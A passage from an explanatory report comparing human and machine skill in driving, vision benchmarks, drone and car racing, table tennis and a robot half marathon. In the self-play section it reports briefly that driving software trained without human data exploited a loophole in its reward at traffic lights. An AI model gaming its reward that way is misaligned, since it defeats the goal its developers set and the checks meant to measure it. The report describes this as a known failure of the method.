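| 16 | 26.0 | 129.7 | 13.0 | 10.4 |
| 17 | 32.5 | 158.3 | 16.3 | 12.6 |
| 18 | 40.6 | 179.9 | 20.3 | 13.9 |

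The monthly rate falls by between 20% and 31% after the first two months. These are rates per driver, so if new drivers drive more miles as they gain confidence, the fall per mile is steeper.

The drivers who got their licences at 18 crashed more than those who got them at 16, despite having two more years of general experience. They had also spent less time as learners, an average of 160 days compared with 200 for the whole sample. People who wait until 18 may differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that general experience does not replace practice on the road.

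If new drivers cover 5,000 to 10,000 miles in their first year, 129.7 crashes per 1,000 drivers is roughly 13 to 26 crashes per million miles. In the IIHS study, human drivers of all ages had 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars had 1.28. The places, roads and reporting rules differ, but a fleet that crashed as often as 16-year-olds do would probably soon lose its permit.

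New drivers also learn to anticipate hazards in those months. *Personality Traits and Beliefs About Peers’ On-Road Behaviors* describes three experiments in which people watched clips of traffic and looked for hazards. Experienced drivers were more accurate than novices in all three. Autoware, the open-source driving system, was also weak at prediction.

New drivers become safer partly for reasons other than skill. In *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?*, Day, Thompson and colleagues (2018) followed newly qualified drivers and found changes in thrill-seeking and in how they felt about being a driver, as well as in ability. A machine doesn't seek thrills, so some of the human learning curve has no counterpart in software.

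*Learning to Drive Safely* reports that many evaluations of driver education found no safety benefit, but that there is substantial evidence for graduated licences, which limit when and with whom a new driver may drive. These licences in effect give teenagers an operating domain that widens as they improve.

### Which comparison is fair

A learner needs about fifty hours of practice to pass a driving test, and even then about 22% of 16-year-old applicants in the licensing study failed the first time. Waymo's cars have to do much better than pass a test, so it is better to compare their miles with the time a person takes to become as safe as an experienced driver.

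Nobody has a firm number for that. Suppose it takes four years of driving 7,500 miles a year at 30 mph, or 250 hours a year. Adding the 50 hours of supervised practice gives 1,050 hours, and Waymo's 447,000 hours is about 430 times as much. The comparison is also uncertain because the models in Waymo's study drove only in simulation, and nobody measured how safe they would be on a road.

LeCun's gap therefore shrinks by a factor of about 20, but people still learn to drive with hundreds of times less driving practice than machines do. The 20-hour figure is a poor measure of that advantage, because a person with 20 hours of practice is a dangerous driver.

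### How error falls with more data

Waymo's study is also the best public evidence on what additional driving data can achieve. Its models use the previous five seconds of data on the positions of nearby road users, the road layout and the state of traffic lights to predict the paths of eight road users at once over the next 11 seconds. They predict each path as a series of small movements, one after another, much as a language model predicts words.

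Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million adjustable parameters, on seven computing budgets. They then measured the models' errors on recorded movements that had not been part of the training. For the best model at each budget, the error followed a power law with a floor:

L(C) = aC^b + L∞

Here C is the amount of computing, b is negative, and L∞ is the error that would remain even with unlimited computing. Under a power law, each improvement takes more computing than the one before. If b were −0.2, for example, halving the removable part of the error would take 32 times the computing.

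The floor may exist because people are unpredictable, in which case no amount of data will remove it. Baniodeh and colleagues think it more likely reflects limits of their study, such as overlapping examples and a sparse description of each scene.

A developer with ten times the computing gets the best results by making the driving model about 4.3 times larger and training it on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing, and they needed much more data for their size. One likely reason is that most driving is uneventful.

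Better prediction doesn't guarantee better driving, because a car's own mistakes change what it encounters next. So the researchers also had the models drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell as the computing used for training grew, again towards a lower limit, though the range tested was too narrow to establish a scaling law. The test rewards driving like Waymo's safety drivers, so it could not show whether a model drove better than they did.

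Academic groups have since found similar curves with far less data. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), an imitation model approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes. If each scene lasts nine seconds, as in Waymo's public data set, that is about 50 hours of driving, the same as a learner's supervised practice.

That plateau may come from the model's design. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) compared planners that output one best path with diffusion planners, which can represent a range of plausible paths. After about 8,000 scenes, the single-path planners gained less from extra data, while the diffusion planners kept improving at a steady rate up to the largest data set. This makes sense where good drivers disagree. If half pass a stopped van and half wait behind it, a single-path planner may learn a compromise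 that neither group would choose, and more examples won't correct it.

### Practice in simulation

Logs of human driving never show what happens after the software's own mistakes. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues argue in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) that collecting more of these logs does not solve this problem. A simulator solves it if the other traffic reacts to the automated car. Waymo found that replaying recorded traffic isn't enough, because the recorded cars carry on as if the automated car weren't there.

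In self-play, copies of the same software drive all the cars in a simulation and learn by trial and error. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that one such system, Gigaflow, covered 1.6 billion kilometres in ten days. That is about a billion miles, more than 600,000 times the 1,500 miles a learner drives.

The drawback is that copies that learn to drive with each other can settle on habits that work among themselves but fail among people. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes software trained this way on a map of Tartu, in Estonia, without any human data. It handled junctions without collisions and nearly always turned from the correct lane, but it ignored stop signs, exploited a loophole in its reward at traffic lights and relied too much on other cars to cooperate. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* found that longer training alone did not make such software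 safe around unfamiliar kinds of traffic. To address this problem, Gigaflow varied the rewards during training so that its simulated drivers ranged from cautious to aggressive.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tried a simpler remedy. They first trained a small network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. Then they ran self-play with a plain reward, plus one for reaching the destination and minus one for a collision or leaving the road, and added a penalty whenever the software's choices strayed far from the imitator's. They tested the result among replayed human traffic:

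| Training | Human driving used | Scenes with an at-fault collision | Scenes in which the car left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with a human anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Half an hour is less than LeCun's teenager needs, but the software also practiced through self-play. That amounted to about 63 years of simulated driving, or 550,000 hours, slightly more than the human driving in Waymo's study. The simulator also took its road layouts and starting positions from Waymo's recordings. The method therefore reduces the amount of human data needed but not the total amount of practice, and LeCun's complaint about "massive simulation" depends on that distinction. The reduction is still valuable to developers because the training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

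The software is still not close to being a safe driver. It had one at-fault collision in about 140 nine-second scenes, or one every 21 minutes. The real rate would be lower, because the scenes contain more interaction than ordinary driving and the replayed cars cannot swerve or brake to avoid a collision. But the software received the positions of nearby objects directly and did not have to find them in camera images.

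Rowe and colleagues addressed that last problem. They trained a "teacher" by self-play with exact positions, then a "student" that saw only a rendered world of simple boxes and learned to plan the paths the teacher would take. They then adapted the student's vision to real images. The student scored 38.5 in a photorealistic simulator, compared with 35.7 for the same design trained on human driving, and its scores rose with more self-play. However, it completed only about half of each route on average.

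### Learned worlds and borrowed knowledge

A simulator contains only what its makers put in, so Waymo now uses a generative model to add a wider range of scenes. Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026) describes the model, which is built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and can produce scenes Waymo's cars have rarely or never met, such as snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. This helps with rare situations as long as the generated scenes behave as real ones would. If the simulated snow has the wrong grip, the car may learn the wrong braking distance.

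LeCun instead uses "world model" for systems like his own, which predict an abstract summary of the scene and leave out the unpredictable parts. He thinks that predicting every pixel wastes effort on details nobody could foresee, and in his slides he says that world models should not be video generators or world simulators. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he explains that such a model predicts the next state of the world from the present state and an imagined action. A machine can then search for a series of actions that leads to its goal, even in a situation it has never encountered. For a car, the summary might include the van and the gap beside it but not the leaves blowing across the road.

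Pretrained vision-language models are another source of background knowledge. Waymo's can help interpret an officer's hand signals at the site of a collision. Waymo trains large "teacher" models, then smaller "student" models that reproduce their behaviour in real time in a moving car. Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that even the best models with trillions of parameters hallucinate, and a car cannot discard a bad answer and try again.

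General knowledge can be enough for a machine to manage at least a first driving lesson. In September 2026, some San Francisco tech workers connected ChatGPT to a Toyota Corolla and got it to drive around a parking lot, according to Slashdot's *Tech Workers Made ChatGPT Drive a Toyota Corolla* (2026). This isn't evidence that the model could drive on a street, because a parking lot has little traffic and allows low speeds.

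LeCun's approach also needs a lot of data. V-JEPA 2, one of the models in his slides, was trained on a million hours of video, about 12 times the waking life of a 16-year-old. Video is far cheaper to collect than driving data, and he would regard this training as the machine's equivalent of childhood. His slides show robots planning with the model, but they include no figure for how many hours of driving practice a car would then need, which is the number to compare with the teenager's 20 hours.

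## Laboratory tests of human and machine vision

Driving requires prediction and planning as well as vision, so driving records don't measure vision alone. Researchers can test vision more directly by giving people and models the same images and questions. In 2026 tests, some models judged distances in photographs better than people did, but models also lost track of tangled lines that almost any adult can follow.

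### From ImageNet to distorted photographs

Machines first seemed to match people on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs labelled by category, with 1,000 categories in all. In 2015 a Microsoft team reported that its network's five best guesses missed the right label for 4.94% of test photographs, against about 5.1% for a person. The human figure came mainly from one trained volunteer. The test measured knowledge of categories as much as eyesight, because the volunteer had to tell apart more than a hundred breeds of dog.

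In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that people were far better than neural networks at recognizing objects in photographs distorted by noise, blur and other changes. Training a network on one kind of noise made it very good at that kind, but it could still fail on another that looks much the same to a person. In a later experiment, they gave a picture of a cat the skin texture of an elephant. People mostly answered "cat", while networks tended to answer "elephant".

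The gap then narrowed as training sets grew. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. The best networks, some trained on hundreds of millions of images, beat people on most of the sets, though their mistakes still differed from people's. The people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, too briefly to move their eyes around it, so the test compared networks with a single human glance.

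### Humanity's First Exam

Today's general AI models answer questions about images in words, so researchers can ask them to do much more than name objects. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, some with images and some with text alone. One question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them (four).

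The questions come in families of four close variants. Each family was developed from a seed question that at least one of five models had answered wrongly at least once in four attempts, in May or June 2026. The seed question also had to require no expert knowledge, and a wrong answer to it had to look absurd.

Kelly and colleagues wanted to separate what a model can do at its best from what it does every time. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p and its errors occur at random, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its chance of succeeding every time is p^k. With p at 97% and four attempts, the chance of at least one success is almost exactly 100%, and the chance of four successes is about 89%.

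The top five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their best-case score over families of related variants was 100%. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated attempts and variants, their average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The worst of the 18 models had a gap of 80 percentage points between its best-case and consistent scores.

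The top models fell short on about one family in seven. If all the errors had fallen on the same few families, the consistent score would have stayed near 97%. The models could usually answer these questions, but not reliably.

Because some model had already failed each seed question, the exam overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. People also make mistakes. Someone who got 3% of easy questions wrong at random would answer four in a row correctly only 89% of the time, so a consistent score of 86% isn't necessarily far below a human one.

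Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. That share depends partly on how many questions include an image, but extra reasoning also helped far less with visual questions than with text and symbols. This suggests that the models often failed to extract the necessary detail from the image, which later reasoning could not replace.

Models are also inconsistent on text. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reworded questions from several text tests. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the median model answered 93.8% of the problems correctly in their original wording but only 77.8% correctly in every wording.

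On other image tests, models fail even with several tries. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 questions, all of which people had solved. The best of eight models answered only 65.6% of them correctly within three tries and failed all three tries on the rest.

### Tests against young children

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) compared models with children. Its 388 questions test skills that people develop early, such as matching shapes, following lines and picturing a solid object from another side. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%, while the best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, averaged 49.7%.

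Eighty children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12 took a 20-question version of the test in one 45-minute class. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* gives approximate scores from a chart: 40% for three-year-olds, 65% for six-year-olds and 88% for twelve-year-olds. Gemini scored about 45%, and most other models did worse than the three-year-olds. The age comparison is rough because there were only 20 questions and the children all came from one school.

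Scores on the full test rose quickly. The newer ones below come from the model card for *Kimi K3*, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Test-taker | Score | Could write and run code |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94.1% | No |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5% | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.9% | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.4% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2% | No |

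Part of the rise may come from running Python code, which lets a model enlarge a corner of the image, count pixels or lay one shape over another. The adults could do none of these things. Developers may also have trained later models on similar puzzles. Fable 5's score therefore doesn't establish that it sees as adults do, even though it nearly matched them on this test with the help of tools.

In a hands-on comparison in June, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* also found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many image problems that the previous year's models had failed. But it rated their geometric reasoning as no better than a young child's.

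### Following a line through a tangle

One BabyVision picture shows a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core, each joined by a winding line to one of three coloured bins. The lines cross, and the test-taker must work out which bin each item is connected to. The cup is connected to the blue bin, the newspaper to the yellow bin and the apple core to the green bin.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview matched the cup to the green bin and the apple core to the blue bin. Its written reasoning describes the cup's line as running left, curving down the outside, then going along the bottom and up to the green bin. Chen and colleagues attribute the error to switching lines at a crossing. A single switch between the cup's line and the apple core's is enough to send each item to the other's bin.

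The model chose the right bin for the newspaper, but only because yellow was the last one left. *HumanSightBench* warns that a correct answer does not prove a model found the right evidence.

A person usually solves the puzzle by following one curve and continuing in the same direction where it crosses another. Chen and colleagues think that models instead describe the line as a list of verbal directions. "Goes left, then down" can describe several lines at the same crossing, so the model loses track of the one it was following. Their explanation is plausible, but a model's written reasoning may not match what its network computed, so the transcript is better evidence of what went wrong than of why.

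In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) studied the same weakness with harder images. People solve such puzzles by looking repeatedly, using each glance to decide where to look next. Most current models convert the image only once, into a fixed set of numerical pieces. They can shift attention among those pieces while reasoning, so they could do something like take a second look. Zhang and colleagues tested whether they do.

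The 85 questions cover 17 tasks, such as tracing a rope through its crossings, counting patches of grassland in an aerial photograph and spotting differences between two panels. A program drew each puzzle from random shapes and positions, so the right answer was certain and a short verbal description was no help in finding it. An image generator then made the drawing look like a photograph. Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about 34 seconds per question. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Fable 5 scored 3.5%.

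The models undercounted, and by a wider margin when there were more items. When asked to compare panels, they tended to report no change, and every run missed at least 73% of the real differences. On three tracing tasks, most attempts went wrong within the first step or two, and no attempt in 18 runs followed a path correctly to the end.

A model that chose correctly at 90% of steps would still be on the right path after six steps about half the time. The tested models did much worse, so a small chance of error accumulating over a long line does not explain their early failures.

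Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest lifted its score only from 2.4% to 10.6%, while the cost per question rose almost a hundredfold. Writing code helped more. Fable 5 reached 50.6% when it could write its own image-processing programs, but it took about 14 minutes and $7.63 per question. In a hedge maze, one agent's program misclassified a shadowed hedge as a path and joined two openings that a wall separated. The agent accepted the result, although it could have caught the mistake by looking at the picture it had just drawn.

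These scores may soon be out of date. Epoch AI, a research group, tests whether models can use the official instructions to find assembly errors in photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% in November 2025 to 80% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to *让 AI 学会“挑刺”*, a report by the Chinese news site IT之家.

### Depth, gaps and distances

Judging which object is in front, or whether something will fit, matters more to a driver than tracing ropes. Two tests of GPT-6 Astra from autumn 2026 had opposite results on whether humans or the model make these judgments better.

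*FlowBench* (2026) tests people and models on the positions of objects after something in the scene moves. On questions about relations, such as which object is closer, people answered 87.2% correctly and GPT-6 Astra 94.2%. On questions with a distance threshold, such as how many objects lie within a certain range, people scored 71.3% and the model 85.6%. People often answered as if nothing had moved. When the movement changed which object was in front, they scored 54%, and every wrong answer matched the original scene. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the size of the model's lead is uncertain.

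People scored 93.1% and GPT-6 Astra 53.6% on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a test from Scale Labs and the start-up Elorian, according to the Russian news report *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026). The test's 522 tasks use still images and video, and include judging whether a car can pass between parked cars, what a person intends to do, and who in a room holds unspoken authority. The testers attributed 94% of the models' errors to missed visual cues and 5% to faulty logic.

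The two results can both be right. *FlowBench* requires exact measurement, which people do badly when they have to imagine the change. The Scale Labs test relies on cues that people notice without trying, such as posture or where someone is looking. A driver needs both skills, but uses the second to guess whether a pedestrian at the kerb is about to cross.

### Why the scores don't transfer to a car

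A low score on these tests doesn't mean that a self-driving car has poor vision. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes autonomous vehicles as a notable exception to robots' trouble in unstructured places. The cars have several advantages over a general model given a single picture.

A car with lidar measures how far away objects are, so it doesn't have to work out from an image which of two objects is in front. Tesla's camera-only cars do, though they can also use the way objects shift in view as the car moves.

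Video corrects random lapses much better than it corrects a network's failure to recognise a certain kind of object. Suppose the software misses a pedestrian in one frame out of 20, at random. At ten frames a second, it would miss the pedestrian for half a second, or five frames in a row, only about one time in three million. But errors in successive frames are rarely independent. If an unusual costume causes the software to miss a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next frame too, because the costume is still there.

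Driving software has a narrower task than the models in these tests. It doesn't have to count household objects, for example, and developers train it on enormous numbers of road scenes. Some of the weaknesses could still matter on the road. The software has to trace the right lane markings through roadworks, where old and new lines cross, and it has to connect a row of cones into a line to recognize that a lane is closed. Waymo's cars have entered closed lanes, but its public filings don't show whether such a weakness was involved.

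Laboratory tests are easier than driving in one respect, because they give models plenty of time. GPT-6 Astra took a median of about three minutes per furniture photograph, and a car at 65 mph would travel more than three miles in that time. High scores that depend on long reasoning or writing code would therefore not carry over to a moving car.

Best-case accuracy helps a car little, because the car can't retry a junction it has misread. Suppose that each mile of driving requires ten visual judgements (an invented figure), each of which would cause an injury crash if wrong. A car with 97% accuracy would make 300,000 such errors in a million miles. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles from all causes, so under this assumption they get at most one such judgement in 15 million wrong.

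No exam of this size could detect an error rate that low. A model that answered all 544 questions in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly could still have a true error rate as high as about one in 180, by the rule Kalra and Paddock applied to fatal crashes. Such tests are better for finding the kinds of images that models misread than for measuring how often they misread them.

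## Machines that race and play against people

The vision tests gave models minutes to answer, but a racing drone or a table tennis robot has to sense and act within a fraction of a second. Since 2022, machines have beaten champion drone pilots and ranked table tennis professionals, and a humanoid robot has run a half marathon faster than any person. Driverless race cars still lap slightly slower than a professional driver. These contests test the last stage of driving, in which software turns a plan into precise movement.

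### Drone races

In drone racing, a pilot wears a headset showing live video from a small four-rotor aircraft and steers it through a series of gates. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, raced their autonomous drone, Swift, against three human champions on a 75-metre lap with seven gates. The pilots had a week to practise, and their drones matched Swift in weight, shape and propulsion. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time, half a second faster than the best human time. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower.

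Swift had to estimate its position from its own camera and motion sensors. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) describes time trials in which external cameras supplied a drone's position almost perfectly, and a learned controller flew faster than the same three champions. So by 2022, a drone with near-perfect position data could already fly a known track faster than the best human pilots.

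The organisers of an Abu Dhabi competition in April 2025 banned such help and allowed each drone only one camera. A drone from Delft University of Technology beat three human world champions in a knockout. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the drone's best time for two laps was 16.56 seconds, and that one human pilot finished another heat in 19.14. But staying in the air mattered as much as speed, since the results list no finishing time for any of the drone's three human opponents, or for the drone itself in the final.

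A person won the next contest, in January 2026, when the South Korean pilot MinChan Kim narrowly beat an autonomous drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute in a best-of-nine final. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports that Kim waited for the drone to make a mistake and then took advantage of it.

### From camera image to motor command

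Swift's software tracks visual features from one camera frame to the next and combines them with readings of acceleration and rotation to estimate the drone's position, speed and orientation. This estimate drifts at racing speed, so a neural network also finds the corners of the gates in the image. Because Swift has a map of the track, it can work out where the drone is from where those corners appear. A Kalman filter, which weights each estimate by its uncertainty, uses this to correct the drift.

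A second, much smaller network, called a policy, then chooses an action. It takes in the drone's estimated state, the position of the next gate and its own previous action. It outputs the total thrust and the rate of rotation about each of three axes, the same four quantities that human pilots control. A conventional flight controller converts these into commands for the motors.

The policy learned by trial and error in simulation. It earned points for getting closer to the next gate and keeping it in the camera's view, and lost points for jerky commands and crashes. Training took 100 million simulated steps, or 50 minutes on a single workstation. If each step represents a hundredth of a second, the steps add up to about 280 hours of flying.

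A policy trained this way tends to fail on a real drone, because real air behaves differently from simulated air and fast flight blurs the camera image. Kaufmann and colleagues flew the drone around the real track for about 50 seconds while external cameras measured its true path. They recorded how much its position estimates and accelerations differed from what the simulator predicted, added those errors to the simulator, and trained the policy for another 20 million steps. In simulated tests with realistic errors, three other methods that lacked this correction could not complete a lap.

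One of those methods was to vary the simulated drone's properties at random, so that the policy learns to fly a range of drones that should include the real one. The Delft team made this work, varying most properties by 40% or 50% in training. Its network also commands the motors directly, 500 times a second. Bahnam and colleagues found that their simulator predicted real lap times well but crash rates poorly, because it did not accurately model the vision errors that sometimes caused real crashes.

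### Reaction speed

Swift takes 40 milliseconds to go from sensing to command, while expert pilots take 220 on average. At 22 metres per second, roughly Swift's top speed, a drone travels 0.9 metres in 40 milliseconds and 4.8 metres in 220.

A short delay also permits stronger corrections. In the one-line model of a reaching hand, the correction strength k can be about 9 per second without overshooting when the delay is 40 milliseconds, but only 1.7 per second when it is 220 milliseconds. People partly make up for their longer delay by predicting, but Swift still flew tighter turns than the champions and overshot less.

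Swift and the human pilots each had a sensory advantage. The pilots saw 120 images a second, while Swift's camera supplied only 30. But Swift had motion sensors that measured the drone's acceleration, much as the inner ear does for a person, while the pilots stood on the ground and couldn't feel the drone accelerate.

Cars have more to process. Amaritei, Blackadder and colleagues (2026), in *(hu)Man vs. Machine*, measured a delay of 277 milliseconds in the software of a student driverless racing team at Oxford Brookes University. They cite typical reaction times of 600 to 700 milliseconds for people driving, and about 330 for elite racing drivers who only had to press a button. They warn against reading too much into such figures, because an experienced driver who knows the track often expects an event and has a response ready, which a test with a surprise signal doesn't measure.

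### Race cars against a professional driver

The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) gives each team the same type of single-seater, equipped with lidar, radar and cameras, and the teams write the software. The league compares the cars' driving with that of Daniil Kvyat, a former Formula 1 driver.

| Date | Circuit | Driverless car's gap to the human driver, per lap |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Yas Marina, Abu Dhabi | About 10 seconds |
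| November 2024 | Suzuka, Japan | None recorded; the car crashed on its warm-up lap |
| November 2025 | Yas Marina | 1.58 seconds |
| September 2026 | Not stated | 0.85 seconds, by the series' own figure |

RACER's *Year 2 for the A2RL brings the wow factor to autonomous racing* (2025) reports best laps in 2025 of 57.57 seconds for Kvyat and 59.15 seconds for the driverless car from the Technical University of Munich (TUM), a gap of 2.7%. The car started ten seconds ahead, and according to GPblog, Kvyat stayed behind it because the run was an exhibition and nobody intended him to overtake. Semafor's *AI race cars are catching up to human drivers* (2025) says that he failed to catch up, which makes the contest sound closer than it was.

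The latest figure, a gap of 0.85 seconds to the series' reference drivers, Kvyat and Juju Noda, comes from Sports Illustrated's *A2RL* and may describe the best car on a familiar track. PlanetF1's *AI is getting frighteningly close to matching F1 drivers around a circuit*, reporting from the league's September race at Imola in Italy, puts the cars between one and five seconds a lap slower than human drivers.

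Student competitions give a cleaner measure of control, because one event consists of driving in a circle as fast as the tyres allow. Amaritei and colleagues found that in Germany the three best driverless cars took 70% longer per circle than the three best human-driven ones in 2019, but only 6.6% longer in 2025. The time for a circle of radius R is 2π√(R/a), where a is the sideways acceleration, so the driverless cars reached about 35% of the human-driven cars' sideways acceleration in 2019 and about 88% in 2025. The cars themselves differ, so software does not account for all of the remaining gap.

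Progress on short, well-studied tracks hasn't carried over everywhere. In June 2026 a driverless Xiaomi YU7 GT lapped the Nürburgring, a German circuit more than 12 miles long, in 10 minutes 29 seconds. Jalopnik's *I Am Unmoved By The Autonomous Nürburgring Lap Record* notes that a human driver had lapped the circuit in the same model in a little over seven minutes. Xiaomi may have chosen a cautious pace for a first attempt, so the lap is a poor guide to how fast software could drive there.

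### Table tennis

Table tennis adds an opponent who is trying to make the machine fail. Sony's robot, Ace, swings a racket on a jointed arm that slides along rails. Nine cameras around the court locate the ball 200 times a second, to within about 3 millimetres. Three more cameras follow the ball through movable mirrors and measure its spin from the motion of the logo printed on it. A policy trained in simulation sets the arm's next movement every 32 milliseconds.

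*Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026) reports matches that the robot, Ace, played in April 2025. Ace won three of five matches against elite players, who had trained for more than ten years, and lost both matches against professionals. It won points mainly by returning the ball consistently, while people won points with shots that were faster and had more spin than their average shots. When one ball clipped the net, Ace's arm began to change course 49 milliseconds later. People need 100 to 250 milliseconds to correct a movement they are watching.

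A year later Ace was beating professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists matches against eight of them between February and April 2026, and Ace beat seven at least once, including Miyuu Kihara, ranked 26th in the world among women, and the Olympic silver medallist Miu Hirano. Hirano thought Ace could reach the top ten among women but only about 50th among men, who might break through its defence with stronger serves and more power. Her view fits the results of the matches with outside umpires, in which Ace won every match against the two women but only half of its matches against one man and a third against the other.

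Sony had retrained the policy with a larger network, but it had also made the arm lighter and fitted stronger motors, so better software explains only part of the improvement. The conditions favoured Ace too. Its opponents had never played it before and had no chance to look for weaknesses, while Sony had added shots from earlier matches to Ace's training. Ace also had nine extra viewpoints around the court that human players lack.

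### The Beijing half marathon

On April 19, 2026, a humanoid robot from the Chinese smartphone maker Honor ran a half marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds. The human record is 57 minutes 20 seconds, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Humanoid robot outruns humans at half-marathon in Beijing* (2026). The winning robot in 2025 took 2 hours 40 minutes, and only six robots finished that year.

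The winner navigated by itself. Another Honor robot finished sooner, in 48:19, but people controlled it remotely. Globeistan's *Humanoid robot wins half marathon* explains that the rules multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, which raised this robot's time to just under 58 minutes. Nearly half the robots ran without remote control, according to Nation Thailand's *China’s humanoid robots storm past runners in the Beijing race* (2026).

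Much of this achievement is mechanical. Honor's engineer Du Xiaodi told reporters that the robot has legs about 95 centimetres long and a powerful liquid-cooling system (PBS, 2026). Motors don't tire as muscles do, so long-distance speed is a better measure of how a robot handles heat and power than of its skill. Running does test motor control through balance, since the robot has to recover from thousands of hard footfalls in a row. Some robots did this better than others. Photographs in Associated Press' *A humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing* (2026) show one robot crashing into a board after the finish line and people carrying another away on a stretcher.

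### What the contests leave out

All these machines worked in places their makers knew well. Swift and the Delft drone had maps of the gates. The Delft drone's vision depends on the gates being rectangular, whereas people adapt to other shapes without training. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a change in lighting could make Swift fail. Before the Imola race, the teams received a digital copy of the circuit and had ten days of testing, according to *A2RL’s first international race brings autonomous thrills to legendary circuit*.

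The autonomous racers had more trouble with other vehicles than with the course. Swift had no information about its opponent and flew just as hard whether it was ahead or behind. In 2025 the Delft drone hit a slower one in a race between four autonomous drones, although the same team won the equivalent race in January 2026. In A2RL's first season, cars stopped on the track when another came close, and others queued behind them. The cars now overtake, but two of the five at Imola collided, Al Zaabi (2026) reports in *UAE team Kinetiz triumphs as driverless racing series A2RL makes Imola debut*. When Kvyat raced the Munich car, the track had to be clear of everyone else, according to TUM's *Triumph in Abu Dhabi*.

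Ace faces an opponent on every shot, but that opponent can affect it only through the ball, whose flight follows a few equations. A cyclist or a road worker can do many more things, and for reasons that equations of motion don't capture.

Crashes also matter little in these contests, which reward a machine's best performance. The Delft team's most reliable network completed 88% of 43 flights, each lasting about 23 seconds, so it failed roughly once every three minutes in the air. Most of those failures came from development work or hardware, and a racing team can accept them if the drone is fast on race day. With passengers aboard, even a machine's worst performance has to be good enough. Waymo's cars have one injury crash per 1.5 million miles.

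### Whether control holds back road driving

The evidence suggests that raw control is not what holds back self-driving cars on dry roads. Everyday driving rarely uses more than about a third of the available grip, while the Munich car came within 3% of a professional who was using nearly all of it. None of Waymo's recalls over closed lanes, floodwater, school buses and police signals describes a car that failed to follow its chosen path. The simulated crashes of Autoware, the open-source driving system, came from errors in prediction and planning.

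People in racing also describe decision-making as a difficulty. Michael Sonderby, who runs the Abu Dhabi company SteerAI, told Al Zaabi that the biggest challenge is turning all the inputs into a decision fast enough.

This argument has a gap, because Waymo's crash record comes from cities with little snow and so includes few tests of control on slippery roads. A weakness in that kind of control would hardly show up in the recalls.

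Control matters most when there is little grip or little time. Suppose a car at 65 mph has to avoid an obstacle by moving two metres sideways. If its tyres can produce an acceleration a in any direction, the fastest such move takes 2√(2/a) seconds, with half the time spent accelerating sideways and half straightening out. On a dry road, where a is 8 metres per second squared, the move takes one second and the car travels 29 metres, while braking to a stop takes 53 metres. A car that can swerve precisely could therefore avoid obstacles that it has no room to stop for. But it also needs perception and prediction to determine whether the next lane is empty.

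On ice, a may be only 1 metre per second squared. From 30 mph, stopping then takes about 90 metres and the same swerve takes about 38 metres. The car also has to detect how little grip it has, which may be possible only when the tyres begin to slide. Racing teams avoid much of this uncertainty by warming their tyres and practising on the same surface. Even so, the driverless car at Suzuka spun its wheels on the warm-up lap and crashed before its race began.

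## Robots that handle objects in homes and factories

Machines lag furthest behind human physical skill in handling objects, which requires the kind of contact that racing drones and driverless race cars try to avoid. In one of the strongest results of 2026, humanoid robots from the Californian company Figure completed 56% of their attempts to pick up toys, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes that were new to them.

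### Why contact is hard

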